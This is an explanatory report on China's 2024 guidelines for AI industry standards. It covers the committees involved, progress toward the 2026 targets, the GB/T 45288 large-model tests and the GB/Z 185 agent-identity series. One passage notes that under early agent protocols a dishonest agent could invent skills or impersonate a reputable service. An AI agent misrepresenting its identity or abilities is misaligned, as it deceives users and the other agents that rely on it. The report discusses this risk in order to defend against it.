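# China's 2024 guidelines for a national system of AI industry standards

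## What do the Guidelines say, and what kind of document are they?

A technical standard is a shared written specification, such as the definition of a term, the format of a piece of data, or the method for testing a chip or a chatbot. China's central government plans much of the country's standards work in advance, and its ministries publish guides to the standards that some industries need. In mid-2024, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and three other bodies published such a guide for the national AI industry, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), or "the Guidelines" for short. The Guidelines are a plan for which standards to write. They contain no technical requirements and do not oblige companies to do anything.

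MIIT, the lead author, makes industrial policy and approves standards for the sectors it oversees. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and generative AI services. The National Development and Reform Commission is the state's economic planner. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves and publishes national standards. MIIT's science and technology department first released a draft on its own, dated 17 January 2024, and gave the public two weeks to comment. The final text is dated 5 June 2024, and the central government's website posted it on 2 July.

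The Guidelines close with three "assurance measures", which are to improve the technical committees, train specialists and promote the standards to companies. The verbs are mostly "encourage" and "guide", and the document includes no budget, no penalty, and no drafter or deadline for any single standard. Dong Jian of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, one of the main drafters, told state television that standards help to set the threshold for entering a market and that norms for AI safety draw technical red lines, in an interview carried by Huanqiu's *事关人工智能产业标准化建设 最新指南发布!专家解读* (2024). Finished standards can do that, but the text of the Guidelines doesn't support such a strong description of their purpose.

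The format is common in Chinese policy. A similar plan for data, *国家数据标准体系建设指南*, also has seven lettered parts and a numerical target for 2026. MIIT and SAC issued another, *国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2024版）* (2025), for smart manufacturing in March 2025.

### The kinds of Chinese standard

How a planned standard will eventually affect a company depends on the standard's legal type. These types come from the Standardization Law. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, translated the 2017 revision as *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017). NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* lists that revision as the current text.

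Mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB, are for matters of health, life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves them or authorizes another body to do so, and nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that does not meet them. They take a long time to write and cover little of AI so far, though SAC (2026) has ordered work on one that would set basic safety requirements for applications of AI agents.

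SAC approves recommended national standards (GB/T), which are voluntary. But the market regulator's rules for national standards, *国家标准管理办法* (2022), say the state encourages their use in government procurement, infrastructure and public services. The law also requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, and a company faces civil liability if its product falls short of a standard it has disclosed.

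National guidance documents (GB/Z) suit technology that is still changing. SAC revised the rules for them in April 2025. According to SESEC's *Revision "Administrative Provisions on National Standardization Guiding Technical Document" Published*, a committee can now pass one with a simple majority, rather than the two thirds needed for a national standard, and has 12 months to finish it, rather than the 18 allowed for a recommended national standard. The cover shows no implementation date because the document is for reference only. Some may later become full standards. On 30 April 2026, the market regulator and SAC approved a batch of 16, which opens with a framework for grading how intelligent an "AI device" is (*关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告*, 2026).

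A ministry approves industry standards for its own sector, such as MIIT's YD/T series for communications, and files them with SAC. The regulator's 2023 rules, *行业标准管理办法*, make these standards recommended unless a law, an administrative regulation or a State Council decision provides otherwise. A ministry may not write one where a recommended national standard already exists, and must withdraw its own once a corresponding national standard takes effect. Associations of companies or researchers can also write standards, which bind their members by agreement and can be adopted by anyone else. The law also recognises local and company standards, but these play little part in the AI plan.

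### The targets for 2026

The Guidelines set three numerical targets to reach by 2026:

- over 50 new national standards and industry standards;
- more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards;
- participation in the formulation of at least 20 international standards.

The Guidelines set clear numbers but are less clear about what counts towards them. The standards target covers national and industry standards, so on a plain reading it excludes guidance documents and association standards, and none of the 50 has to be mandatory. The Guidelines also give no date from which a standard counts as "new". A recommended national standard normally has 18 months from the official project plan to submission for approval, with one possible six-month extension. Work that began in July 2024 would therefore have reached that stage between January and July 2026, which makes the target year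 roughly one drafting cycle away. The deadline is also slightly imprecise, since the Guidelines say only "by 2026", while the sister plan for data specifies the end of 2026.

The company target is the vaguest. The Chinese term, 宣贯, covers both publicising a standard and putting it into practice. When the draft came out, SESEC took the target to mean 1,000 enterprises effectively promoting and implementing AI standards. Half a year later, although the Chinese wording had not changed, SESEC described it as 1,000 enterprises taking part in official publicity sessions, which is much easier to meet. On that looser reading the target is modest, since China already had more than 4,500 AI companies, according to the figure SESEC cites.

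Taking part in an international standard, as the target puts it, could mean anything from leading the project to commenting on a draft. Official totals have since well exceeded 50. By August 2026, an MIIT vice minister was citing nearly 200 "key" AI standards, as reported in Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026), but "key standard" is not a category in the target.

### The seven groups

The body of the plan sorts the standards into seven groups, lettered A to G. Most entries in these groups have a sentence on what the standards should regulate, followed by a list of the kinds of standard to write. The entries do not give the standards' titles.

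| Group | Sub-headings | One example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Basic general purpose | Terminology; reference architecture; testing and evaluation; management; sustainability | Evaluating the energy efficiency of AI systems |
| B. Basic support | Data services; chips; sensors; computing equipment; compute centres; system software; development frameworks; software and hardware collaboration | Test methods for AI accelerator modules |
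| C. Key technologies | Machine learning; knowledge graphs; large models; natural language processing; speech; computer vision; biometrics; human-machine hybrid intelligence; agents; group intelligence; cross-media intelligence; embodied AI | Exchange formats for biometric data |
| D. Intelligent products and services | Robots; vehicles and other conveyances; mobile devices; digital humans; smart services | Making AI features on mobile devices usable for older people |
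| E. Empowering new-style industrialization | R&D and design; pilot testing; production; marketing services; operations management; upgrading of key industries | Virtual pilot testing of an industrial process |
| F. Industry applications | Cities; scientific computing; agriculture; energy; environmental protection; finance; logistics; education; healthcare; transport; culture and tourism | Healthcare (the text lists only areas here) |
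| G. Safety and governance | Safety; governance | Assessing the ethical risks of an AI system |

A knowledge graph is a store of linked facts, a digital human is a computer-generated figure that talks and moves, and embodied AI acts through a physical body such as a robot's. Group intelligence concerns many machines that plan and move together, and cross-media intelligence handles combinations of text, images, video and sound. "New-style industrialization" is the official phrase for modernising industry, and in practice group E is about factories.

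The introduction to the Guidelines also divides the AI industry into four layers. The basic layer consists of computing power, algorithms and data. The framework layer above it is the deep-learning software that developers use to build models. The model layer covers large models and similar technology, and the application layer covers the use of AI in other industries. The Guidelines do not map the seven groups onto these layers, but most of the matches are clear. Group B fits the basic layer and, through its entry on development frameworks, the framework layer. Group C fits the model layer, and Groups D, E and F fit the application layer. Groups A and G apply to all four layers.

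The layers and groups do not match exactly in places. Algorithms are part of the basic layer, but group B has no entry for them, and machine learning is in group C. According to the introduction, the model layer has driven the industry's recent change, yet only one of the 38 entries is specifically for that layer. Large models for language and speech also appear under the language and speech headings.

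That total of 38 comes from the official Chinese text, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), which numbers the entries in every group except F. The counts give a rough idea of the Guidelines' emphasis. Two entries concern safety and governance, while 15 concern hardware, manufacturing, or products and services, not counting the eleven application areas in group F. Of those 15, four concern hardware alone (chips, sensors, computing equipment and compute centres), six concern manufacturing and five concern products and services.

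The count somewhat overstates the imbalance because the entries vary widely in length. The safety entry covers eight families of standards, from data and models to finished products, while several of the manufacturing entries are a single line. Safety also comes up in other entries, such as the one on speech, which includes methods for detecting faked audio. Still, the Guidelines are mainly a plan for building an industry. Their declared goal is to seize the opportunities for development in AI, and safety standards are meant to provide assurance for that development.

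### What changed from 2020 to the final text

The Guidelines replaced a 2020 set led by a different body. Huanqiu's *五部门印发《国家新一代人工智能标准体系建设指南》* (2020) reproduces the notice for the earlier set, dated 27 July and issued by five bodies led by SAC, with MIIT listed last. In the 2024 Guidelines, MIIT is listed first, the Ministry of Science and Technology is no longer an issuer, and the full title adds the word "industry".

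The earlier goals were also softer: preparatory research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and an initial system of standards by 2023. AGORA's English text of the *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide* (2020) has eight parts, ending with "security and ethics", and does not list large models among its technologies. It lists eleven technologies across two parts, five in one and six in the other, so SESEC overstated the growth when it wrote that the 2024 draft widened the list of key technologies from five to twelve. The draft kept seven of the eleven in some form, dropped brain-inspired computing, quantum computing, pattern recognition and virtual reality, and added large models, agents, group intelligence, cross-media intelligence and embodied AI.

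MIIT's January 2024 draft of the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* had six parts. By June, the four issuers had added another, group E, which expanded smart manufacturing from one entry among the industry applications into a group of six entries. They also removed smart homes from the applications and cut the rest to a single sentence.

The final text also drops one of the draft's four targets, which was for at least 60% of planned projects on shared key technologies and on application development to produce standards. That target would have tied research programmes directly to standards work, and the final text keeps only a general aim of closer links between the two. The other three targets are unchanged. The published English translations have "at least 50" new standards in the draft and "over 50" in the final version, but the Chinese draft, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（征求意见稿）*,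 and the final Chinese text both use 50项以上, which strictly means 50 or more.

The consultation barely changed the wording of the safety and governance entries, but a less obvious change had more effect on who does the work. In January, MIIT planned to rely on an existing coordinating body, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Working Group. The final text doesn't name that group and refers only to establishing and improving technical organizations, which left room for MIIT to set up its own committee that December.

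No successor edition had appeared by early December 2026. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that produced the English translations, noted in its edition of the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), published in October 2025, that it had not seen a 2025 version. In June 2026 an MIIT official, Fan Bin, described the ministry's next priorities for AI standards, including agents, embodied AI and risk control. He did not mention a new edition, according to Chen Lin's account in *工信部：将加速“人工智能+”系列标准落地工业、交通、医疗* (2026).

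Neither of two similar documents from 2026 replaces the Guidelines. Shanghai's guide to AI standards for 2026 to 2028, reported in Yicai's *《上海市人工智能标准体系建设指南 （2026—2028年）》印发* (2026), sets targets only for the city. The national "2026 edition" that Huanqiu covered in *两部门发文围绕六大部分系统布局,聚焦人工智能测量问题* (2026) deals with metrology, or how to measure AI systems consistently. A new edition of the Guidelines may also come out later than the year in its title, as the "2024 edition" of the smart-manufacturing plan did in March 2025.

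## Who writes the standards, and have the targets been met?

China's standing technical committees are responsible for the standards, since the Guidelines do not assign any standard to a drafter. Three committees handle most of the AI standards. Companies and research institutes supply the experts, who draft and debate the texts in working groups.

### The three committees

TC28/SC42 is the AI subcommittee of TC28, the national committee for information technology standards. SAC approved its creation in March 2020, and SESEC (2020) reported that more than 70 experts attended its first plenary that August, with 300 more online. Its work ranges from basic definitions to risk management, governance, products and applications. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) provides the secretariat. In July 2025 the subcommittee had 62 expert members, 602 member companies and 27 working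 groups, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It formed 12 of the groups in 2024, ten of them for particular industries. It mainly produces recommended national standards and guidance documents, but also drafts some industry standards.

The subcommittee treats the Guidelines as the main guiding document for its work, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). MIIT, which led the Guidelines, also administers the parent committee, TC28, and guides it jointly with SAC, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*. TC28 began its fifth term on 29 May 2026 with 114 members. Its new chair, Xiong Jijun, is a vice minister of MIIT, while the vice chair comes from SAC and the secretary-general from CESI (SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week*).

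MIIT/TC1 is the ministry's own committee for writing industry standards. MIIT announced it on 30 December 2024, and it was the ministry's first such committee, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). Its secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. The first 41 members included senior staff from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and TechNode also listed experts from SenseTime, iFlyTek, Unitree Robotics and the carmaker Changan. A year later the committee had eight working groups and more than 800 member organisations. Zheng Zhiming, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chairs it, and Wei Kai is secretary-general, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

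TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes national standards under the guidance of CAC. Its AI safety working group is WG9. According to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), TC260 handles the security of generative AI and the identification of AI-generated content, while TC28 handles trustworthiness and management.

Many other committees have smaller roles. CESI's report lists TC609 for training data and TC599 for chips. TC28 also works with the committees for coal, steel, finance and medical devices on standards for those industries.

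### From proposal to publication

A recommended national standard starts as a proposal, which SAC must approve as a project. A working group then drafts the text, the public can comment, and the committee votes before SAC gives final approval and publishes the standard.

TC28/SC42's working group on trustworthy AI used this process to develop GB/T 46347-2025, a standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks. It began as project 20231740-T-469, where the first four digits give the year and the T stands for a recommended standard. The standard draws on ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to AI risk management, on a Chinese adoption of the general risk standard ISO 31000, and on TC260's safety governance framework, but it has its own scoring system. SAC published it on 5 October 2025, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates*. The work therefore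 took between 21 and 33 months, depending on when in 2023 the project began.

CESI has since announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC expects state-affiliated and large private companies to start asking their suppliers for such assessments, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to follow a voluntary standard.

Guidance documents are usually faster. The seven-part series on connecting AI agents has project numbers from 2025, and the market regulator presented the finished series on 26 June 2026. Three documents on industrial foundation models had a planned drafting time of only nine months.

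The drafts can still change a lot. SESEC reported that participants at a July 2025 seminar on those three documents objected to the names, the definitions of key terms, the scope and the structure. At a workshop in April 2026, experts from chipmakers and other organisations reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing, seven of them guidance documents. Feedback on one draft, for a common way of programming different makes of chip, was overwhelmingly negative because its requirements were beyond what many major chipmakers could do, which made it too ambitious even for a guidance document.

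### Where the remits overlap

MIIT's founding plan for MIIT/TC1 gives the new committee five areas of work:

- terminology, testing and reference architecture;
- datasets, hardware and software platforms;
- foundation models and industry models;
- guides to applying large models and managing their development;
- safety governance, including risk, ethics, data security and information security.

TC28/SC42 already covered nearly all of this, and the last area also overlaps with TC260's. CESI's overview of the field lists both TC28 and MIIT/TC1 for machine learning, computer vision, speech, embodied AI and agents.

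The overlap is visible in individual projects. TC28/SC42 has been working on an industry standard for collecting embodied AI data (project 2024-1326T-SJ, in the electronics series), while MIIT/TC1 has prepared one for benchmark tests of embodied AI (project 2024-1328T-YD, in the communications series).

Several bodies try to coordinate the standards work. The National AI Standardization General Group is responsible for deciding which committee handles which technical content, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025*. The final Guidelines no longer mention the group, but it was still meeting in July 2025. MIIT/TC1 also coordinates its early reviews with the AI committee of the China Communications Standards Association, and SESEC reported that the association's chairman, Wen Ku, described a clear division of responsibilities between them.

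SESEC still sees potential for competition between the new committee, MIIT/TC1, and the older TC28/SC42. It cites MIIT/TC1's ambition and speed, and the position TC28/SC42 has built in China and in the international AI committee. It has also suggested that TC28/SC42 is using guidance documents on chips to establish itself ahead of other committees.

Any rivalry between the committees is likely to stay limited. MIIT oversees MIIT/TC1 and administers the parent committee of TC28/SC42, and CESI is also a vice-chair organisation of MIIT/TC1. National standards replace corresponding industry standards, which prevents lasting duplication but also lets TC28/SC42 displace MIIT/TC1's work. CESI and CAICT, the institutes behind the two committees, therefore seem more likely to compete for leadership of a subject than to leave companies with two conflicting sets of standards.

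### Access for foreign companies

Foreign companies can take part in the drafting, but few appear in the records of the main AI projects. SESEC noted that Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts of the national series on large models. Mostly Chinese companies, including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, have led a newer project on the maturity of companies' AI use. SESEC has observed working-group discussions, so the meetings are not closed to Europeans.

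SESEC advises foreign companies to get involved while a text is still a guidance document. Experts at the December 2025 meetings said the documents on agents and on grading smart devices might later become recommended or even mandatory standards. Some finished work will be familiar to European companies. The risk-management standard, for instance, shares a source with European standards work, so a company preparing for the EU's AI Act may have already done part of the same work.

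### Counting the standards

Official counts of China's AI standards range from just over 40 to 344, mostly because they include different things. Only some of the figures help show whether China has met its target of 50 new national and industry standards.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Comparable with the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 280 | 83 national and 197 industry standards in the national framework, at any stage | No |
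| July 2025 | 52 | 27 national and 25 industry standards already published | Partly, since some predate the Guidelines |
| December 2025 | 344 | 136 national and 208 industry standards in the framework, at any stage | No |
| December 2025 | 88 | MIIT/TC1 standards past working-group review | No |
| June 2026 | Over 40 | National standards issued since the start of 2025 | Closest, but with gaps |
| August 2026 | Nearly 200 | "Key" standards developed, with no start date | No |

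The framework totals include planned standards as well as finished ones. Between July and December 2025, the number of national standards in the framework rose by 53, just over the target, but these were newly identified projects. According to SESEC's summary of the meeting, 127 of the 197 industry standards were in development in July and 45 were still at the research stage before drafting.

SESEC's breakdown of the national standards covers only 50 of the framework's total of 83: 27 published, 20 in development and 3 at the research stage. The other 33 may be guidance documents, since CESI listed more than 20 projects of that kind in the same week, but neither organisation confirms this. SESEC's other report on that week gives 83 national and 53 industry standards as published, but the 83 is almost certainly the framework total, mislabelled.

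Some of the 52 standards published by July 2025 predate the Guidelines. China already had a national standard on AI computing resources and another on knowledge graphs in 2022. The reports by CESI and SESEC list 14 recommended national standards with 2025 numbers, 11 from TC28/SC42 and three from TC260. The total number of new national standards is higher.

Securities Times' *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* reports SAC's count of over 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025. This is the best available count because it covers published documents from a known period. It leaves out industry standards and anything issued in the second half of 2024, so in those respects it is too low to compare with the target.

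In another respect, the figure is probably too high. One of SAC's three examples, the series on grading smart devices, is a set of guidance documents. That series has nine parts, and the series on connecting agents has seven. If SAC counted every part of both, 16 of its "national standards" were guidance documents, and only about 25 were the kind of standard the target covers.

MIIT/TC1's figures for the end of 2025 do not fill the gap, because none of them covers published standards. On 30 December, 88 of its standards had passed working-group review, 52 were waiting for ministry approval, 18 were under research and 22 were waiting for final approval. SESEC does not explain how these categories relate to each other. The 22 waiting for final approval had a good chance of being published in 2026.

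MIIT's "nearly 200 key standards" is the largest official claim of finished work, but it is the least useful figure. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) uses the word "formulated", but the Chinese verb, 研制, means to research and develop. Xinhua's Chinese report doesn't break the figure down by type or year. The figure may be a running total, since MIIT/TC1's database already held about 200 domestic AI standards in December 2025.

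China has very probably met the target if guidance documents count. SAC's national figure is then fewer than ten short, and the rest could come from industry standards, from late 2024 or from the months since June 2026. Without the guidance documents, the shortfall is about 25. Enough other standards to cover that plausibly exist, given the 22 near approval at MIIT/TC1 and the output of other industry committees, but nobody has published the list needed to check.

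### International standards

The target for international work is much easier to meet, because China only has to take part in formulating at least 20 standards. Over 100 Chinese experts are registered with ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international AI committee, and they sit on all five of its main working groups. By July 2025 the committee had 81 standards in its portfolio. Chinese experts have almost certainly contributed to 20 of them, though the Guidelines presumably count only recent work.

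Leading a standard is a more demanding test. In CESI's July 2025 figures, China led nine of the 81, the United States eight and the EU 31. By December, China had led six to publication and was leading five more. The six cover subjects including data quality, the controllability of automated systems and the performance of classifiers. Two of them date from 2021 and 2022, so at most four came after the Guidelines. Chinese experts also chair the working groups on data and on computational methods.

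China's position is far stronger at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. According to CESI, China led 96 of the 100 standards in the ITU's group for AI-enabled multimedia applications, while South Korea led three and Brazil one. MIIT/TC1 has taken its benchmark tests for embodied AI to the same part of the ITU. The number of standards China leads therefore depends heavily on which organisations are counted.

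By the latest total, China leads work on 78 international AI standards. Wang (2026) reported the figure in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, from a briefing on 24 November 2026 by the market regulator, which houses SAC. Of these, 29 cover common foundations and 49 cover particular industries, the latter spread over 15 technical bodies. The total includes only standards in ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, so it excludes those at the telecommunication union.

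The 78 are standards that China is leading or has led, whatever stage they have reached. The examples in SAC's briefing include a published standard on predictive maintenance (spotting faults in machines before they fail), two on managing water systems, and a smart-city project that had only just been approved. The total therefore can't be compared with the six published standards. It can't be compared with the 11 published and unfinished standards from December 2025 either, because those cover just one committee and the regulator gave no list showing how many of the 78 belong to it. The briefing also included a different set of 78, the national standards that China is translating into 12 languages. The first 15 of these translated standards are out.

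Officials also point to foreign use of this work. People's Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) reported that the EU had adopted the Chinese-led standard on data quality as an important basis for assessing AI compliance. At the briefing, Fan Kefeng, a vice president of CESI, made the weaker and safer claim that EU bodies use it as an important technical reference.

Leading an international standard does not commit China to using it at home. Chinese experts lead work on the ISO/IEC guide to handling the risks of generative AI, and drafters from Alibaba Cloud have used its framework for a national proposal. But the drafters told the working group in December 2025 that the guide's technical specifications were unlikely to suit China directly and that they planned substantial changes. SESEC reported that many of the Chinese experts there wanted to publish the national version first.

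### The 1,000 companies

Neither MIIT nor SAC has said how many companies promote or apply the standards. CESI's July 2025 report repeats the target of 1,000 but gives no measure of progress.

Membership figures are the nearest substitute. TC28/SC42 had 602 member companies in July 2025 and MIIT/TC1 had more than 800 member organisations by December, but many members probably belong to both, and the second figure may include institutes and universities. A company can also join a committee without applying its standards. Far fewer organisations are reported to have taken part in testing. CESI had evaluated large models for ten organisations by July 2025, and six companies completed CAICT's first round of embodied AI tests.

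## What do the large-model standards require?

The Guidelines cover large models in two sentences. The first covers technical requirements for training, running and deploying a model. The second lists four kinds of standard to write: general technical requirements, evaluation metrics and methods, assessment of service maturity, and evaluation of generated content. The first three kinds match the first three parts of a national standard, GB/T 45288, almost word for word. No part is devoted to the fourth, although Part 2 covers some of it.

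The State Administration for Market Regulation issued Part 3 of the standard (*Artificial intelligence: Large-scale model, Part 3*, 2025) on 24 January 2025 and Part 1 (*Artificial intelligence: Large-scale model, Part 1*, 2025) on 28 February. The cover of Part 2 (*人工智能 大模型 第2部分*, 2025) gives 28 February as the date of both issue and entry into force, and the file carries an electronic time stamp from that March. SESEC dated the publication of all three parts to 29 December 2025, at least ten months too late.

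Going by the correct dates, the series was published within nine months of the Guidelines. Drafters normally have 18 months just to submit a draft, so work on the series had probably begun by June 2024. If so, the Guidelines' entry on large models partly described existing work, and the series is weak evidence that the Guidelines led to new standards.

### Part 1: general requirements

Part 1 defines a large model as a deep-learning model that has a complex architecture, is trained on a large amount of data, can handle complex tasks and can generalise to some extent. According to a note, such a model generally has at least 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Many models small enough to run on a phone exceed this threshold, so the series applies to far more than the leading chatbots.

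According to the same note, the logarithm of a fully trained model's number of parameters (N) is proportional to the logarithm of the amount of its training data (D), or log N = k log D. The definition gives no value for k, so a developer can't use it to work out how much data a model needs.

The requirements in Part 1 cover six areas: computing resources, software tools, data, the model, industry applications, and the service platform and its components. They take up about five pages, with roughly two on the tools and one on the model. Like the Guidelines, Part 1 is as much about the industrial system around a model as the model itself. It has no grading scheme, so a company can claim to meet it but can't earn a level under it.

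### Part 2: testing a model

According to the introduction to the series, institutions had produced more than a hundred large models and rankings, and users struggled to judge them. Part 2 therefore sets out a common list of 46 tasks, 30 for understanding content and 16 for generating it. The tasks range from classifying a text to answering questions about a video.

The tester first decides which of seven types the model belongs to, based on whether it handles text, images, audio or some combination, and the type determines the tasks. A text model has 12 basic tasks, including translation, summarising and conversation, and five "enhanced" ones: long documents, mathematics, understanding code, writing code and producing structured data. The model takes the enhanced tests after passing the basic ones, but Part 2 sets no pass mark, so the tester has to decide what counts as a pass.

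Each ability within a task needs at least 200 test items. Mathematical reasoning has five abilities (arithmetic, algebra, geometry, everyday problems and statistics), so on a literal reading it needs at least 1,000 items. The tester runs the whole set three times and averages the results. A script can score the answers against a reference, or trained people can rate them. Part 2 also allows another large model to judge the answers, with human checks.

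For most of the understanding tasks, the main measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a bank gives a model 200 customer messages, 20 of which are complaints. The model labels 15 messages as complaints and is right about 10 of them. It also correctly leaves 175 messages unlabelled, so its accuracy is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. A model that labelled nothing as a complaint would score 90%.

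Part 2 warns of this problem and includes other measures that expose it. Precision is the share of the model's complaint labels that are right, here 10 out of 15, or 67%. Recall is the share of real complaints that it found, 10 out of 20, or 50%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is 0.57, a much better guide to how the model would perform at the bank.

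Human raters score most generated content. They give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, then score it on eight dimensions: relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, instruction-following, truthfulness and harmfulness. A higher harmfulness score means a safer model. A model gets a 5 if it strictly refuses all potentially harmful questions and gives no indirect help, and a 3 if it handles common cases but may partly answer complex or veiled ones. Harm includes violence, discrimination and content that conflicts with China's "core socialist values".

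The criteria for the overall score concern correctness, quality and the user's expectations. They don't mention harm, so an accurate but dangerous answer that gives the user what they wanted could still earn a 5 overall. The tester also reports a weighted average for each dimension, but Part 2 doesn't give the weights. The rating scale is in an informative annex, so it is only guidance, even for a company that has chosen to follow the standard.

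Translation is the only generation task with an automatic measure, BLEU, which scores a translation by the runs of words it shares with a reference translation. All the others use human scoring, even writing code, although a computer could check whether a program runs and gives the right output. The main table's definitions of two writing tasks, expanding a text and continuing one, are also the reverse of those in the detailed clauses.

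A bigger weakness is that Part 2 supplies no test questions. Testers build their own sets from public and new material and update them regularly, so two laboratories could follow the standard faithfully and give the same model quite different scores. This does little to solve the problem of competing rankings. Regular updates do help when test questions end up in training data. The World Internet Conference's *认知对齐·场景深耕·生态协同* warns that this has happened with some of the main public benchmarks, and that leading models trained on them score well in tests and poorly in use. But Part 2 has no procedure for checking whether a model was trained on the test questions.

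The tasks also leave out most of what a safety evaluator would want to know, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. CESI has presented the series as a way to ensure that performance, safety and services comply with the law, but Part 2 has little on safety beyond one of the eight rating dimensions. A separate standard, which CSET translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers the safety of generative AI services.

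A 2025 guide for financial institutions in the Chengdu–Chongqing region, *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南*, nevertheless cites Part 2 as a basis for comparing language models before choosing one.

### Part 3: grading a service

Part 3 grades three types of services around a model: platforms for building or using large models, model development and customisation for a client, and inference and operation, which means running a model for the client. The definition of a platform explicitly excludes the model itself.

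An assessor scores the service in several areas, weights the scores and converts the total into a maturity level. Suppliers can use the assessment to find their weak points, and customers can use it to compare suppliers. But a customer who wants to know how well a supplier's model reasons still needs the tests in Part 2. A 2025 standard for large models in government, *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求*, cites both Part 1 and Part 3.

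Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba Cloud helped to draft Parts 2 and 3. This is normal in standards work, and these companies know the technology best, but it means that suppliers helped to write the tests and grades their customers will use to judge them.

### The parts in preparation

The committee originally planned five parts and has since added two more, on code and speech, both as guidance documents. The four remaining parts were still in development in December 2025, according to SESEC.

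| Part | Subject | Planned type | Project number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Computer vision | Recommended national standard | 20253396-T-469 |
| 5 | Multimodal models | Recommended national standard | 20253399-T-469 |
| 6 | Code | Guidance document | 20252036-Z-469 |
| 7 | Speech | Guidance document | 20252037-Z-469 |

On the usual timetable, Parts 6 and 7 should be finished by the end of 2026. Parts 4 and 5 should reach the approval stage between mid-2026 and mid-2027, so they may miss the target year. The same working group is writing guidance documents on testing video models and on software for running large models on a user's own device.

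### Agents

An agent is a system that can plan, use tools and carry out a task with some independence. GB/T 45288 does little to test these abilities. The closest task in Part 2 checks whether a model can break a job into steps and order them sensibly. In the drafting notes for its own standard on testing agents, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (2026) argues that agents need to be tested in real business settings to check that they reach the goal and follow the rules along the way.

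The main result of the Guidelines' entry on agents so far is GB/Z 185-2026, the seven-part series from June 2026. It covers how agents from different companies connect to each other, rather than how well they perform.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ACPs*, a separate academic design for connecting agents, give the example of a personal assistant that works with a hotel-booking agent to plan a trip. Under the national series, as explained in MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), the process would look roughly like this:

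1. The hotel agent's owner applies to an identity registration service. Once the agent passes verification, the service creates an account, assigns a unique identity code and issues credentials (Parts 2 and 3). The assistant needs an identity of its own too.
2. The hotel agent registers and publishes a description of what it can do (Part 4).
3. The assistant searches for a suitable agent through a discovery service (Part 5).
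4. The two agents check each other's identity before they interact, and access controls determine what each may do.
5. They then work together, either one to one or in a group (Part 6). The hotel agent can call on outside tools, such as a room database (Part 7).

Part 1 of the series sets out the architecture, with separate domains for users, agents, identity management, connection services and outside resources.

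Other protocols already do some of this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents communicate. MIIT argues for a Chinese series on the grounds that there is no consensus on these protocols and that they do not fully meet the industry's needs. The clearest difference is in identity. According to *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), early versions of A2A relied on "agent cards", files in which agents declared their own identity and abilities, so a dishonest agent could invent a skill or pose as a reputable service.

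The Chinese series deals with the second of these risks better than the first. A registration service verifies each agent, and can later suspend it or revoke its identity. But MIIT's explanation doesn't mention any test of an agent's claimed abilities, so a properly registered agent could still exaggerate them. To prevent this, *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* suggests letting an agent appear in searches as a financial adviser, for instance, only if it has a credential from a recognised financial authority.

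It is also unclear how well such a system would work at national scale. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (September 2026), which has an author at CNNIC, the body that runs China's .cn domain, argues that current agent protocols leave registration, trustworthy identification and discovery at scale largely unresolved, though it doesn't single out GB/Z 185. The paper's prototype handled more than 29,000 searches for agents a second, which suggests that the problem is solvable.

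More than 70 companies, universities and institutes drafted the national series, and they took in over 600 public comments. They also built a prototype to check the core functions, and more than 50 companies were running pilots by late June, according to Chen Lin's report of an official briefing. A month later, Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported that agents in key industries had received the first 2,000 or so identity codes. These figures come from officials and state media, and they are better evidence of interest in the series than of agents from rival companies working together.

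At its June 2026 meeting, the committee discussed topics that the series leaves out: ways to evaluate agents' abilities and memory, a grading system, and rules for agents that trade with each other.

### From guidance document to formal standard

Guidance documents used to attract little attention because they are not binding. At a press conference in June 2026, SAC highlighted two sets of them, the agent series and the one on grading smart devices. SESEC concluded that such documents increasingly lead to formal national standards and may form the basis of future market access requirements.

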